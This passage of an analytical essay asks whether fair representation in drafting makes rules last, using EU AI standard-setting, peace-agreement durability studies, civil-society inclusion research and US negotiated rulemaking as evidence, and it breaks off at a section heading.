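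The dispute had caused a delay of over a year, and some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that companies wanted it. Even so, industry's numbers were not enough to win. Civil society experts say they made a difference in the working groups, but the Commission had the power to refuse the text.

### Leaving the decision to elected bodies

Some critics think better representation on such committees would still leave the wrong people in charge. The AI Act requires providers to reduce the risks of high-risk systems to an "acceptable" level. Deciding how much risk to people's rights is acceptable is a political choice, and in *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to make it. Adding campaign groups doesn't fully solve this, because their founders appointed themselves. On this view, elected representatives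 should decide after hearing companies and campaigners in public, so that voters can judge the result.

In a less ambitious proposal, the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw want the Commission to take charge of politically contested standards by issuing "common specifications", its own binding technical rules, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the AI Act lets the Commission do this only if the standards process fails. Voters don't elect the Commission, so the proposal would make the process more public but not fully democratic.

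Companies lobby public bodies too. Pacheco (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's reopening of laws on sustainability, agriculture and migration in response to outside lobbying. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that labs would likewise press a central AI regulator for favourable rules, as would lawyers, media companies and other groups whose income AI threatens. And few legislators could judge whether a proposed test would detect a dangerous model.

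Supporters of elected bodies can answer that a government can hire experts without letting them decide. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. Supporters can answer the lobbying objection by saying that a public body can be held responsible. The Ombudsman could find fault with the Commission, but could only encourage it to influence the private standards bodies. This argument is good on accountability but less convincing on capture, because few voters will ever choose a candidate because of the wording of a technical standard.

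### Remedies and their limits

Critics who want to keep stakeholder processes but make them less unequal most often propose paying for participation. The EU already gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumers' organisation in standard-setting, €833,000 to the environmental one and €366,000 to ETUC, for work on all products, not only AI. The Commission's evaluation found that EU money covers most of these organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory considers it often insufficient. EU-level funding doesn't help much with national committees, where the votes are. In HLF Workstream 3's *Annexes survey results* (2024), eight of 14 member states had no contact person to help small firms, academics and societal groups take part in national standard-setting.

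Public funding also gives politicians leverage over the groups that receive it. According to EEB, an environmental federation with an interest in the outcome, a group in the European Parliament recommended restricting civil society's funding and advocacy in November 2026, although it had not established any wrongdoing by the organisations it examined.

Reserved votes would address power more directly. But the hypothetical example of the state and the three labs showed that extra seats without a veto add no formal power, and a reserved vote that the majority can always override adds little more. Arnstein warned about officials who hand-pick a few "worthy" representatives who answer to no community, so the groups concerned would need to choose who casts the vote.

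Corporate Europe Observatory wants the standards bodies to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI and know most about it. That is a reasonable objection to a ban, but disclosure would let those companies declare their interests and still take part. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, which is a better reason to withhold drafts than to withhold their authors' names.

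Drafters could also be required to give written reasons for rejecting comments. They wouldn't have to accept any comment, but commenters would see whether anyone had considered their point, and could easily publicise a reason that made no sense. Writing reasons takes time, however, and JTC 21 was already so late that it set strict time limits on resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

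### Why a captured rule may last

If the critics are right, a captured rule may last for a long time because it demands so little of the strongest parties. They have no reason to leave it, and they may defend it as proof that a stricter one is unnecessary. Those who think rules last by consent would also expect it to survive. The critics differ in expecting weaker participants to win only some changes of wording and perhaps a few inexpensive duties, but nothing that labs would spend much to avoid. When a duty becomes expensive, they expect companies to get it delayed or removed, however many groups helped to write it.

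If groups without a veto won a costly duty that labs had opposed throughout, and the duty survived, that would be evidence against the critics. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 comes close, but in that case a public body with a veto was on the groups' side.

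## Does a fair process predict a lasting agreement?

Researchers can test whether fair talks lead to lasting agreements by scoring past negotiations for fairness and the resulting agreements for durability, then comparing the scores. Cecilia Albin, Daniel Druckman and Lynn Wagner have done much of this work, mostly on agreements to end civil wars. Agreements that came out of fairer talks should have held more often if fair representation makes rules last. If rules last because those able to break them consent, the strength and motives of the armed groups should matter more than how fair the talks were.

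### Sixteen peace agreements

In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, Druckman and Albin examined 16 agreements signed between 1979 and 1996, 11 of them in the 1990s. They took the sample from George Downs and Stephen Stedman, whose work on treaty depth and on spoilers supports the case for consent.

Downs and Stedman graded each agreement as a failure (1), a partial success (2) or a success (3). An agreement was a success if large-scale violence stopped while peacekeepers were present and they could leave without the war restarting. The grades cover two years, so a "stable" agreement in these studies is one that survived its early years. Downs and Stedman also scored each conflict's difficulty from 0 to 8, adding a point for each condition present, such as a party likely to sabotage the agreement, a hostile neighbouring state or natural resources that the fighters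 could sell.

Druckman and Albin scored the agreements' texts on the four principles of distributive justice. A principle got 0 if it was absent and 2 if the agreement would have been fundamentally different without it. Two coders worked independently, and their total scores correlated at 0.87, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

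In *Equality Matters*, Albin and Druckman (2012) added a procedural justice score for the same agreements. Coders read accounts of the talks and judged how much each of procedural justice's four principles had mattered.

| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Equality in the terms and stability | 0.76 |
| Difficulty of the conflict and stability | −0.65 |
| Fair process and equality in the terms | 0.60 |
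| Fair process and stability | 0.58 |
| Difficulty of the conflict and fair process | −0.48 |

Fairer talks tended to produce more stable agreements, but stability correlated more strongly with equality, one of four distributive principles, and with easier conflicts. The other three principles barely correlated with stability (0.10 to 0.16). When Albin and Druckman held equality constant, the correlation between fair process and stability fell from 0.58 to 0.24.

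### How equality links process and stability

The fall to 0.24 follows from three of the correlations in the table. Let a be the correlation between process and stability (0.58), b the one between process and equality (0.60), and c the one between equality and stability (0.76). The correlation between process and stability with equality held constant is

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

The numerator is 0.58 − 0.60 × 0.76 = 0.124, and the denominator is √(0.64 × 0.422) = 0.520, so the result is 0.24.

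The process may still matter a good deal. If fair talks lead to equal terms, and equal terms keep the peace, then holding equality constant removes most of what the fair talks achieved. A regression on the same three correlations gives equality a standardised coefficient of 0.64 and fair process one of 0.19. Multiplying 0.64 by 0.60, the correlation between fair process and equality, gives 0.39. That is the part of the original 0.58 correlation between fair process and lasting peace that runs through equality. On this reading, about two-thirds of the benefit of a fair process comes from the terms it helps to produce.

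The figures would look the same if something else, such as a military stalemate that left both sides ready to compromise, had caused both the fair talks and the equal terms. Albin and Druckman found that equality accounted for the link regardless of the difference in power between the parties, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

"Equality" covers several kinds of provision. Equal treatment gives all groups the same rights and opportunities, and equal shares divide political power evenly among them. Agreements built around these two tended to last. Equal measures, such as matching steps to disarm, did not have the same benefit. Albin and Druckman conclude that a fair process helps negotiators reach equal terms but doesn't guarantee them.

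Negotiators can also reach equal terms in talks that were not very fair. In the 1979 talks that ended white minority rule in what became Zimbabwe, British mediators controlled the process throughout, and the two sides never negotiated directly. The mediators repeatedly threatened to recognise the existing government if the rebels did not make concessions. The agreement still received the highest possible score for equality, and Downs and Stedman graded it a success.

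### What so few cases can settle

*Drivers of Durable Peace* (Wagner and Druckman, 2016) lists the scores for all 16 agreements. Six have almost the same score for fair process, but their outcomes cover the full range.

| Agreement | Fair process | Equality | Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1993 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 3 | Failure |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 4 | Success |
| Liberia, 1995 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 6 | Partial success |
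| Namibia, 1989 | 0.81 | 2.00 | 0 | Success |
| Nicaragua, 1987 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1 | Success |
| Angola, 1991 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 4 | Failure |

Namibia and Nicaragua were easy cases, which may be enough to explain their outcomes. Zimbabwe and Angola were equally difficult, and their process scores differ by only 0.03. The fairness of these six negotiations alone could not have predicted which agreements would survive.

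The published scores give a correlation of 0.58 only if Rwanda is excluded and El Salvador counts as a partial success. Druckman and Albin made both changes after reviewing what happened to the agreements. They dropped Rwanda because they considered the deal coerced and its principles of justice meaningless in practice. They lowered El Salvador to a partial success because its government had not carried out the promised economic and social reforms.

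Both decisions are defensible. Removing a fair-looking agreement because it failed can make fairness look more effective than it is, but these changes did not have that effect. With all 16 agreements and the original grades, the correlation between fair process and stability is 0.64, falling to 0.38 when equality is held constant. The finding that equality explains most of the link therefore depends partly on how two cases are treated.

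With 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.58 runs from 0.10 to 0.84, using Fisher's z-transformation with a standard error of 1/√12. The same method gives a range from −0.33 to 0.68 for the figure of 0.24. A sixteenth case would barely narrow either range. The data are therefore consistent with the process having either no separate effect or a large one once the terms are equal. These ranges are a rough guide because the agreements are not a random sample.

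A single error can also matter in a sample this small. Druckman and Albin's table gives Angola's 1991 agreement 0 for equality and its 1994 agreement 1.33, while Wagner and Druckman's reverses these scores. Wagner and Druckman's table is probably right, since both original coders gave the 1994 agreement 0 for all the distributive principles together. If Druckman and Albin's were right, the correlation between fair process and equality would fall from 0.60 to about 0.36, and equal terms could explain much less of the benefit of fair talks.

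Druckman and Albin tried to compensate for the small sample by comparing matched pairs of agreements, which they had students score again. Among the difficult conflicts, Bosnia's agreement had more justice in its terms than Cambodia's and lasted better, as the theory predicts. Among the easy ones, Guatemala's agreement had more justice in its terms than El Salvador's but lasted slightly worse. Druckman and Albin argued that El Salvador's agreement had really done badly and that Guatemala's dealt with past grievances instead of the causes of the war. They may be right about both countries, but this pair gives the theory little support because it fits only after they reinterpreted the scores.

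### Fifty agreements, and what happened to representation

In a later, larger study, *Justice Matters*, Druckman and Wagner analysed fifty peace agreements from 1957 to 2008. Their index of lasting peace covers the eight years after each agreement and includes reconciliation between former enemies, security and government institutions, and the economy.

They found a statistically significant path from a fair process, through fair terms and a stable agreement, to a more peaceful society. Fairness had a stronger effect on lasting peace than the control variables, which described the conflict and its setting. In the 16 cases, by contrast, lasting peace correlated at −0.72 with the difficulty of the conflict and at only 0.45 with a fair process, and the latter correlation was not statistically significant. The larger sample deserves more weight, but it is not a fully independent check because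 the same researchers enlarged their earlier sample and kept much of their method. An earlier conference paper on 50 civil wars, *Negotiating peace* (Druckman and Wagner, 2017), reported the same path, so it should not count as further confirmation.

The most important result for anyone handing out seats is that Druckman and Wagner traced the effect of a fair process on lasting peace to two of the four principles of procedural justice, fair treatment and transparency. They credited none of it to fair representation. Interviewed by Walker in *Justice, Turning Points, and Bridging Research and Practice*, Druckman named "social conduct" as the main insight of the research, meaning open talks in which the parties feel fairly treated.

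Under the coding rules in the studies of 16 agreements, fair treatment meant that participants had a chance to influence the process "beyond being invited to the table", as Wagner and Druckman put it. A consultation that gathers a thousand comments and changes nothing could score well on representation and badly on fair treatment. If the peace research is a guide, organisers of AI talks should worry less about how many people take part and more about whether they can see the drafts and get a proper hearing.

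The study doesn't support the claim that representation by itself makes agreements last, but it doesn't refute that claim or show that representation makes no difference. Representation may be necessary without being enough, since nobody can be treated fairly in talks they aren't part of. It may also vary too little for its effect to be detectable. Governments and the main armed groups take part in almost any talks that end a civil war, and a factor that is nearly the same everywhere can't explain why some agreements last and others don't. A principle can also drop out of an analysis like this because it overlaps with the others.

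Eight years is also a fairly short time. Mozambique's 1992 agreement had the highest process score of the 16 and full marks for equality, and it started successfully. The rebel movement, Renamo, became a political party with equal rights, and the peace lasted about two decades. But Renamo never won an election, and its members' job prospects hardly improved. Renamo, which had kept a military wing, returned to violence.

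Druckman and Albin had noticed in 2011 that many of the agreements shared an underlying weakness. They gave former rebels seats in political systems where the majority decides, which left them little power over legislation. Critics of powerless seats would expect similar disappointment among civil society groups that are repeatedly consulted and then outvoted, although those groups, unlike former rebels, could not restart a war.

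### Eleven older negotiations

The same researchers have also studied talks in calmer settings than civil wars. In *The role of justice in historical negotiations*, Wagner and Druckman (2012) examined 11 negotiations between governments from 1938 to 1955. The subjects included trade with Turkey, river water shared with Mexico, airfields in Portugal and Saudi Arabia, and the treaty that restored Austria's independence. The United States took part in all of them, and the coders worked mainly from its declassified diplomatic records. They labeled negotiators' statements as problem solving or hard bargaining and scored the fairness of each process.

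Wagner and Druckman have described the result for durability differently over time. *Procedural Justice, Problem Solving, and Negotiation Outcomes*, a conference version from 2010, reported that problem solving led to longer-lasting agreements by way of a fair process (p < 0.025, one-tailed). That version had no scores for the fairness of the terms. By 2012 they had added these scores and reported a strong relationship between fair terms and durability. They now linked fair process, through problem solving, to mutually beneficial agreements. In their 2016 review, Druckman and Wagner write that the cluster of fair process, problem solving and mutually beneficial outcomes "did not relate to durability".

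The later accounts should count for more because they factor in the terms. So the 11 negotiations suggest that a fair process helps governments find better deals, but that long-lasting deals are linked to fair terms.

Even that conclusion is tentative. With 11 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The study's measure of durability, years in force, can also depend on events unrelated to the negotiation. One of the 11 agreements was the 1954 defence treaty between the United States and the Republic of China (Taiwan). The United States ended it 25 years later because it had recognised the government in Beijing, and fairer talks in 1954 would not have prevented that.

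### Trade and the environment

The pattern is nearly reversed in trade. In *Procedures matter*, Albin and Druckman (2014) studied 22 bilateral and multilateral trade negotiations. Fair process correlated very strongly with effective agreements, significantly more strongly than fair terms did. Fair terms helped only when the process had also been fair. According to Druckman and Wagner, equality matters relatively little for effective trade agreements, although it is very important in ending civil wars.

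This is good evidence that process matters outside war, but Albin and Druckman measured how effective the agreements were, not how long they lasted. An agreement can work well for a few years and then collapse when a new government takes office.

Equality may matter less in environmental agreements than in peace agreements. The 1994 Oslo Protocol on acid rain, which Druckman and Albin scored as highly durable, relied mainly on proportionality and compensation to divide the costs of cutting sulphur emissions. Equality mattered only for minor points, such as the number of seats each party had on a conciliation commission. This is only one agreement, but it suggests that the terms people accept as fair depend on what they are dividing. Former enemies may want equal rights, while countries with very different levels of pollution may see identical cuts as unfair.

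The Druckman and Wagner review also contrasts two negotiations on nuclear and environmental risks. States largely followed fair procedures when they negotiated the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and the agreement was effective. The 2009 Copenhagen climate conference broke those procedures and was less effective. Wagner and Druckman noted soon after the conference that many participants blamed its bitter ending on a lack of transparency and inclusiveness.

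The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the two negotiations involved very different sacrifices. Warning a neighbour about a reactor accident requires little of a government, but cutting emissions can affect its whole economy. A better process might have made Copenhagen less bitter without making the cuts any cheaper.

Tørstad (2021), in *After reform*, coded 9,546 statements by states about the legitimacy of three institutions before and after procedural reforms. This design has the advantage of comparing each institution with itself. Wider participation in the UN climate talks and more impartial settlement of trade disputes improved states' views of those institutions, while greater transparency in the UN Security Council worsened their views of it.

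Tørstad also found that the reforms of participation and impartiality improved perceived legitimacy mainly among economically weaker states. Their support may do less to make an agreement last than the support of powerful states. The WTO's dispute system had gained legitimacy from its reform, but its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

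### Whether the process was the cause

Wagner and Druckman argue that a causal reading is plausible because the talks came first, then the terms, then stability and peace. Peace in 1998 can't have made the 1992 negotiations fairer, though it can change how people remember and describe them.

The coders relied on accounts of the talks, and many of the people who wrote them already knew whether the peace had lasted. Few people can have read about Rwanda's 1993 negotiations without knowing about the genocide that followed. A historian explaining a collapse will look for flaws in the talks and may pass over the same flaws in talks that succeeded. High agreement between coders does not solve this, because two people who read the same biased account can give it the same scores. Hindsight would make a fair process look more useful than it was. It is less of a problem for the equality scores, because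 those came from the texts of the agreements, which were written before anyone knew the outcome.

Easier conflicts may also allow fairer talks. Negotiators whose forces are not under attack, and who face no powerful spoiler, can afford to be open and polite. The correlation of −0.48 between difficulty and fair process fits this explanation. Holding difficulty constant, with the same formula as before, gives

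(0.58 − 0.48 × 0.65) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.65²)) = 0.268 / 0.667 = 0.40.

So roughly a third of the association disappears. With 15 cases, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.16 to 0.77, so there may be no effect.

The samples also contain only negotiations that ended in an agreement. If wider participation or greater openness caused some talks to break down, those talks would be missing, and the studies would include the benefits of a fair process but not this harm. The gap is serious for AI rules because anyone deciding whether to admit another group to the talks has to consider the risk of getting no rule at all, as well as how long a rule might last.

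Despite these problems, fair process may still help agreements last. In laboratory experiments, where hindsight plays no part, people accept outcomes more readily when they feel fairly treated, which is broadly consistent with the research on real agreements. That research suggests the effect could be large enough to matter outside a laboratory, but its size is still unknown.

### From civil wars to AI rules

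This research is hard to apply to AI mainly because the parties are different. In a civil war, the groups that ask for a seat usually have soldiers, so including them both represents an affected group and gains the consent of someone who could restart the fighting. Supporters of fair representation and supporters of rule by consent can therefore both cite the successes as evidence. In AI talks, a rule may badly affect a union or an authors' association that has no power to undo it. Peace research provides little evidence about whether including such a group makes an agreement last.

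Equality is also harder to define for AI. Equal terms make sense for a government and a rebel army that will share a country, but it is not obvious what they would be between a lab and a privacy group. Equality is clearer among labs, since a rule can give them all the same duties. But an equal limit on every lab's computing power would closely resemble equal disarmament, and matching military measures were the only form of equality not associated with stable agreements. A small lab might also object that identical duties cost it proportionately more.

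Peace agreements usually fail in public, when people start shooting, but an AI rule can fail quietly if a lab stops doing a test properly or legislators postpone a duty. Peacekeepers also helped carry out many of the agreements in the sample, whereas nobody has comparable inspectors inside the labs. Without such outside help, a fair process might matter more because the rule depends on the parties' goodwill, or less because a lab that secretly breaks the rule can keep both its good reputation and its advantage.

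Trade may be a closer comparison than war for voluntary AI rules, since companies and governments deal with each other repeatedly and bargain mainly over economic advantage. If so, a fair process could matter more for AI rules than the civil-war studies suggest. But the trade research measured how effective agreements were, so it doesn't show whether a fair process makes them last.

Most AI rules are so new that nobody knows which will last, so researchers can judge how they were drafted without the problem of hindsight. Independent raters could now score the fairness of each drafting process and of the terms it produced, publish the scores, and compare them in five or ten years with how the rules have fared. They should score representation separately from fair treatment and transparency, and record which groups could have blocked or broken the rule. With enough rules, this would test whether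 a seat in drafting affects whether a rule lasts when the seat's holder has no other power.

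## Do more parties at the table help or hinder?

A score for the overall fairness of peace talks can't isolate the effect of admitting a group without an army. Some researchers have therefore compared agreements that include such groups with agreements that don't. Nilsson (2012), in *Anchoring the Peace*, made the first statistical comparison, using 83 agreements from 1989 to 2004 between governments and rebel groups in 40 civil wars. Twenty-eight of them included civil society, meaning voluntary organisations such as trade unions, religious associations and women's groups.

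According to Conciliation Resources, including civil society reduced the risk of peace breaking down between the signatories by 64%. Peace counted as broken if fighting between them killed more than 25 people in a year. If an agreement without civil society had a 10% chance of failing each year, it would have a 35% chance of surviving for ten years. Cutting the annual risk by 64%, to 3.6%, would raise that chance to 69%. Inclusion still made a significant difference after Nilsson allowed for economic development and the length and intensity of the war.

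### Who counted as included

Nilsson worked from the texts of the agreements and counted civil society as included if it had a role in the drafting or if the agreement gave it a part in the process that followed. An accord that the warring leaders wrote alone could therefore count as inclusive if it put a women's group on a monitoring body. For AI rules, helping to write an audit requirement would count the same as joining a panel that later reads the audits.

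The 64% figure is therefore poor evidence about drafting seats in particular. Most of the benefit may have come from the later roles, since groups that monitor an agreement can expose violations early. Leaders who intend to keep the peace may also be more willing to let outsiders monitor it, so inclusion may partly reflect their good intentions.

Of the 28 agreements that included civil society, 22 also included at least one political party, and Nilsson found that peace was more likely to last when an agreement involved both. Unlike a charity, a party can win seats in a legislature and vote on how the government carries out the deal. Only six agreements included civil society without a party, too few to show what civil society achieves alone.

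Nilsson also found that including civil society helped overall peace most in undemocratic societies. In *Civil Society and Peace Negotiations*, Wanis-St. John and Kew (2008) found a similar pattern across a range of peace processes. Durable agreements tended to have civil society groups in the talks when the leaders were undemocratic. When the negotiators were democratic representatives, agreements seemed just as durable if civil society had influence only from outside the talks. They claim only a correlation.

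If they are right, a union in a democracy may lose little by having no seat, as long as elected representatives negotiate and listen to it. But union members cannot vote out the company executives who negotiate an AI accord, so the case for a direct seat is stronger for company pledges than for ordinary legislation.

### When every armed group signs

Nilsson also found that a deal does not reliably bring lasting peace even if the government and every rebel group sign it, as Caplan and Hoeffler report in *Why peace endures*. This counts against the view that rules last when everyone able to break them agrees to them.

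Supporters of that position can answer that signing is easy, and that an armed group may sign a deal it would still gain by breaking. They can also answer that the rebels left out of other deals may have been too weak to wreck those deals. Both answers are reasonable, but they mean that drafters can't make an AI rule last just by getting all the leading labs to sign it.

Caplan and Hoeffler's results are a reason for caution about any single estimate. They studied 205 periods of peace after civil conflicts that ended from 1990 onwards, and estimated that only about half lasted 12 years. Few factors reliably explained which ones did. Earlier research had found that UN peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by about half. Caplan and Hoeffler found little evidence of this overall, although peacekeepers seemed to help where they supported a negotiated settlement. Since studies of such a well-researched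 factor can differ this much, Nilsson's 64% could also change a good deal with other data.

Researchers also know too little about why negotiators include civil society. In a review of the field, *Impact of civil society on peace agreements*, Nilsson (2026) still names this as a subject for future research. Until researchers know more, it will be hard to tell whether inclusion makes peace last or mostly happens where peace was already likely to last.

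### Presence and influence

Research on women in peace processes has the same difficulty separating the effect of a seat from the effects of what comes with it. *Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace*, a 2018 article by Jana Krause, Werner Krause and Piia Bränfors, examines who signed 82 agreements from 42 conflicts between 1989 and 2011. Agreements with women among the signatories tended to last longer. They also contained more provisions on political reform, and the parties carried out more of what they had promised. Jana Krause and her colleagues attribute these results to ties between the women who signed and women's groups outside the talks. But women rarely signed peace agreements in those years, so the findings depend on few cases.

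*How to Prevent Civil War Recurrence*, a University of Birmingham summary of a study by Giuditta Fontana and three colleagues, reports that about a third of civil conflicts recur within five years of a peace accord. UN leadership of the process and provisions for including women in society after the war together reduce the probability of recurrence by 37%, which would lower a one-third risk to about 21%. The provisions concern women's part in economic, social and legal programmes. Men could have negotiated all of them, so the finding isn't evidence about who had a seat at the table. The figure also combines two factors and doesn't show how much either contributes.

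Inclusive Peace's *Broadening Participation in Political Negotiations* describes 40 case studies from Thania Paffenholz's research project, covering peace talks and political transitions between 1989 and 2014. The researchers identified seven ways to take part, including a seat in the negotiations, consultations, referendums and mass protest. They concluded that adding groups makes a difference only to the extent that those groups have influence. When women's groups had influence, the parties were much more likely to reach an agreement and carry it out.

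Influence depended partly on things organisers can control, such as how they select participants, how the talks reach decisions and what support participants get. It also depended on whether groups formed strong coalitions and got their proposals to the negotiators. A rights group on an AI drafting body would probably gain more from an analyst who can turn its objections into draft text than from a second representative.

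Hindsight is a problem here too, because a group whose proposals end up in a successful agreement looks more influential than an equally persuasive group in failed talks.

In Liberia, wider participation in peace talks coincided with two other changes, either of which could have kept the peace on its own. Political parties and civil society groups took part in the 2003 talks that ended the country's second civil war, and the war has not resumed. Supporters of fair representation have drawn on Priscilla Hayner's study of these talks. But President Charles Taylor also went into exile a week before the signing, and the UN authorised a force of up to 15,000 peacekeepers.

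### How extra parties can prevent a deal

Research on how wars end gives a reason to limit the number of parties. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), David Cunningham found that civil wars since the Second World War lasted longer when more parties had to approve a settlement before the fighting could stop. Each additional party narrows the range of terms that everyone can accept, and each has a reason to hold out for a better offer once the others have agreed.

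Adding parties can quickly make agreement less likely. If each party independently has a 90% chance of accepting a text, five parties will all accept it 59% of the time, ten parties 35% and 25 parties 7%. Real negotiators do better because they rewrite the text until the doubters accept it, but this takes time and often weakens the text.

Cunningham's result conflicts less with Nilsson's than it first appears, because he counted parties that could keep a war going on their own, which most civil society groups cannot do. In drafting an AI rule, including a leading lab whose agreement is required reduces the number of texts that could pass, while including a union without a veto does not.

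Even participants without a veto can make talks harder, partly because the talks become less private. *Effective Participation in Political and Peace Negotiations* (2021), a paper from IFIT, which advises negotiators, warns that someone who wants talks to fail can also demand wider inclusion as a respectable way to wreck them. IFIT recommends talks that are "inclusive enough", which start small and admit more people as they mature.

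Its main example is Colombia. Talks with the FARC rebels between 1999 and 2002 gave priority to wide participation and failed. The next attempt, in Havana, began in secret in 2012. The negotiators later heard 60 victims of the conflict, in five groups of 12, and received about 67,000 written proposals from the public. They reached an agreement in 2016.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two attempts were a decade apart and differed in much more than participation. Voters, the only outside group with a veto, narrowly rejected the Havana deal in a referendum, and the negotiators had to revise it. Consulting many people had not ensured that a majority would accept the deal.

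### Drafting rules with the people they affect

Negotiated rulemaking is a closer comparison for AI rules than civil wars are. In this process, an American government agency drafts a regulation together with the groups it will affect. Normally an agency writes a proposal, collects public comments and then issues the final rule. In negotiated rulemaking, a committee first tries to agree on the proposal. Under a 1990 law, the committee usually has no more than 25 members, including someone from the agency. People who feel left out have 30 days to comment or apply for a seat.

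The committee members help draft the rule, but the agency decides what it says. The agency should base its proposal on any consensus the committee reaches, as far as the law allows, but it can depart from the text, and the public can still comment. Congress expected the method to produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997) tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus*.

He found 67 negotiated rulemakings that agencies had announced by the end of 1996. They had produced 35 final rules, fewer than one in a thousand of all final rules from those years. Most of his comparisons concern the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had completed 12, more than any other agency.

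An earlier study found that four negotiated EPA rules took an average of 778 days, against 1,108 for the agency's substantial rules in general. When Coglianese included all 12 completed negotiated rules, the average rose to 1,013 days. Adding three unfinished rules, as if the EPA had issued them at the end of 1996, raised it to 1,129. The median was 777 days for the 12 completed rules and 872 for the comparison group, but adding the three unfinished rules raised the negotiated median to 1,104. Coglianese also counted time only from when the agency publicly announced a negotiation, which leaves out months of preparation.

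Opponents challenged about 26% of EPA rules in court between 1987 and 1991. Officials had often put the rate at 80%, but Coglianese found no analysis behind that figure. The rate was 35% (77 of 220) for significant rules under two major environmental laws, and at least 50% (six of 12) for negotiated rules.

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more challenges would still happen about one time in five. But the six challenges do cast serious doubt on the benefit that supporters of negotiation had advertised. A government review had claimed that negotiation cut the rate of challenges to 20%, and at that rate there would be only about a 2% chance of six or more.

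### Who went to court

The six EPA cases mostly contradict the supporters of fair representation, who expect lawsuits to come mainly from groups that had no part in the drafting.

| Negotiated rule | Who challenged it | Part in the drafting | Position when Coglianese wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in schools | An asbestos industry association and others | The association had signed a limited agreement | A court upheld the rule |
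| Underground disposal of hazardous waste | Chemical and waste companies, and an environmental group | The committee had represented these interests | A court upheld most of it and sent one part back |
| Cleaner petrol | Oil companies and their association; tank truck companies | The oil industry had seats; the truckers had none | The EPA revised parts and agreed to revise others |
| Leaks from chemical equipment | A chemical industry association and Dow Chemical | Both had representation | The EPA settled and amended the rule |
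| Wood furniture coatings | Three chemical industry associations | None | Settlement talks continued |
| Data on drinking water | An association of water suppliers | It had a seat | It withdrew the case |

In five of the six cases, at least one challenger had a seat or a representative on the committee. This is fairly strong evidence that a drafting seat does not stop a group from challenging the resulting rule. It doesn't show that seats make groups more hostile, because agencies give seats to the organisations with the most at stake, which are also the most likely to sue.

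Negotiation also created some new disputes. Oil companies felt betrayed when the EPA issued a separate rule that favoured ethanol producers. In the talks on chemical leaks, the industry overlooked a problem with compressors and raised it in court afterwards. Coglianese argues that an agreement raises expectations, so a company that made concessions will resent an unwelcome change more than a company that only submitted a comment.

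An agency could avoid some of this resentment by promising to adopt whatever the committee agrees. In 1996 Judge Richard Posner thought such a promise by an education official sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated", and the court refused to enforce it. Organisers of AI talks would face the same choice. Keeping the power to change the agreed text may leave participants feeling cheated, but giving it up could let a committee full of labs write its own rules.

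### What Harter disputed

The lawyer Philip Harter has been the method's most persistent defender. FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* introduces him as the principal architect of the 1990 law. Harter first objected to how Coglianese measured time. The rule on chemical leaks, for example, took five years partly because Congress changed the underlying law and the EPA merged the rule into a much larger one. When Coglianese counted only the time until each committee's last meeting was announced, the three major negotiated air-pollution rules averaged 763 days, still longer than the 648 days for major air rules in the earlier study.

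Harter also counted lawsuits differently. In 1996 he told Congress that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency issued unchanged. This count leaves out rules that the agency altered after the talks. Coglianese replied that Harter's claim was wrong even with those rules excluded, because outsiders had challenged rules that the participants found acceptable.

Harter's count could help answer the narrow question of whether participants keep a bargain that the agency honours. Coglianese's count is more useful to anyone who wants a rule to last, because a court can strike down a rule no matter whose fault the lawsuit was. Coglianese (2001) later rejected all of Harter's criticisms in a reply, *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*.

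Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, question the small sample and the focus on one agency but conclude that nobody has thoroughly refuted the main findings. The concession is notable because Schuck had proposed negotiated rulemaking in 1979.

### Satisfied participants

Harter's other defence was that saving time and avoiding lawsuits were never the only goals. He argued that affected groups contribute practical knowledge, which makes rules better and more widely accepted. His evidence came from Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein's interviews with participants.

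Kerwin and Langbein (1995) began with eight EPA negotiations, seven of them successful. Of the 101 participants they interviewed, 78% thought the benefits of taking part had exceeded the costs. Environmental groups were significantly less satisfied than others. Even among these participants, 35% said at least one affected interest had no representative. Only six of the 101 came from the failed negotiation, which probably made the results look better.

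The researchers then interviewed participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings. In an early draft, 85% of the negotiators and 76% of the others said the benefits at least equalled the costs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The version published in 2000 was more favourable to negotiation. Schuck and Kochevar report that negotiators were significantly more satisfied on average, rated the scientific analysis more highly and learned more from one another. They also spent nearly twice as much relative to their resources. In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein (2000) call what the method offers a "legitimacy benefit".

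These findings fit the research on procedural justice, including its weaker results for compliance, since a company can value the talks and still sue over a costly clause. Coglianese objects that a rule that satisfies participants isn't necessarily good for the public. A committee can please all its members by passing the costs to people outside it.

The extra effort of negotiating would make it even harder for small groups to keep up, and they already struggle in Europe's AI standards committees. Agencies also seem to have found negotiated rulemaking burdensome. They announced about seven a year in the 1990s but fewer than three a year between late 2007 and early 2013, and the law required 11 of the 13 announced in that later period.

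### Why the findings differ

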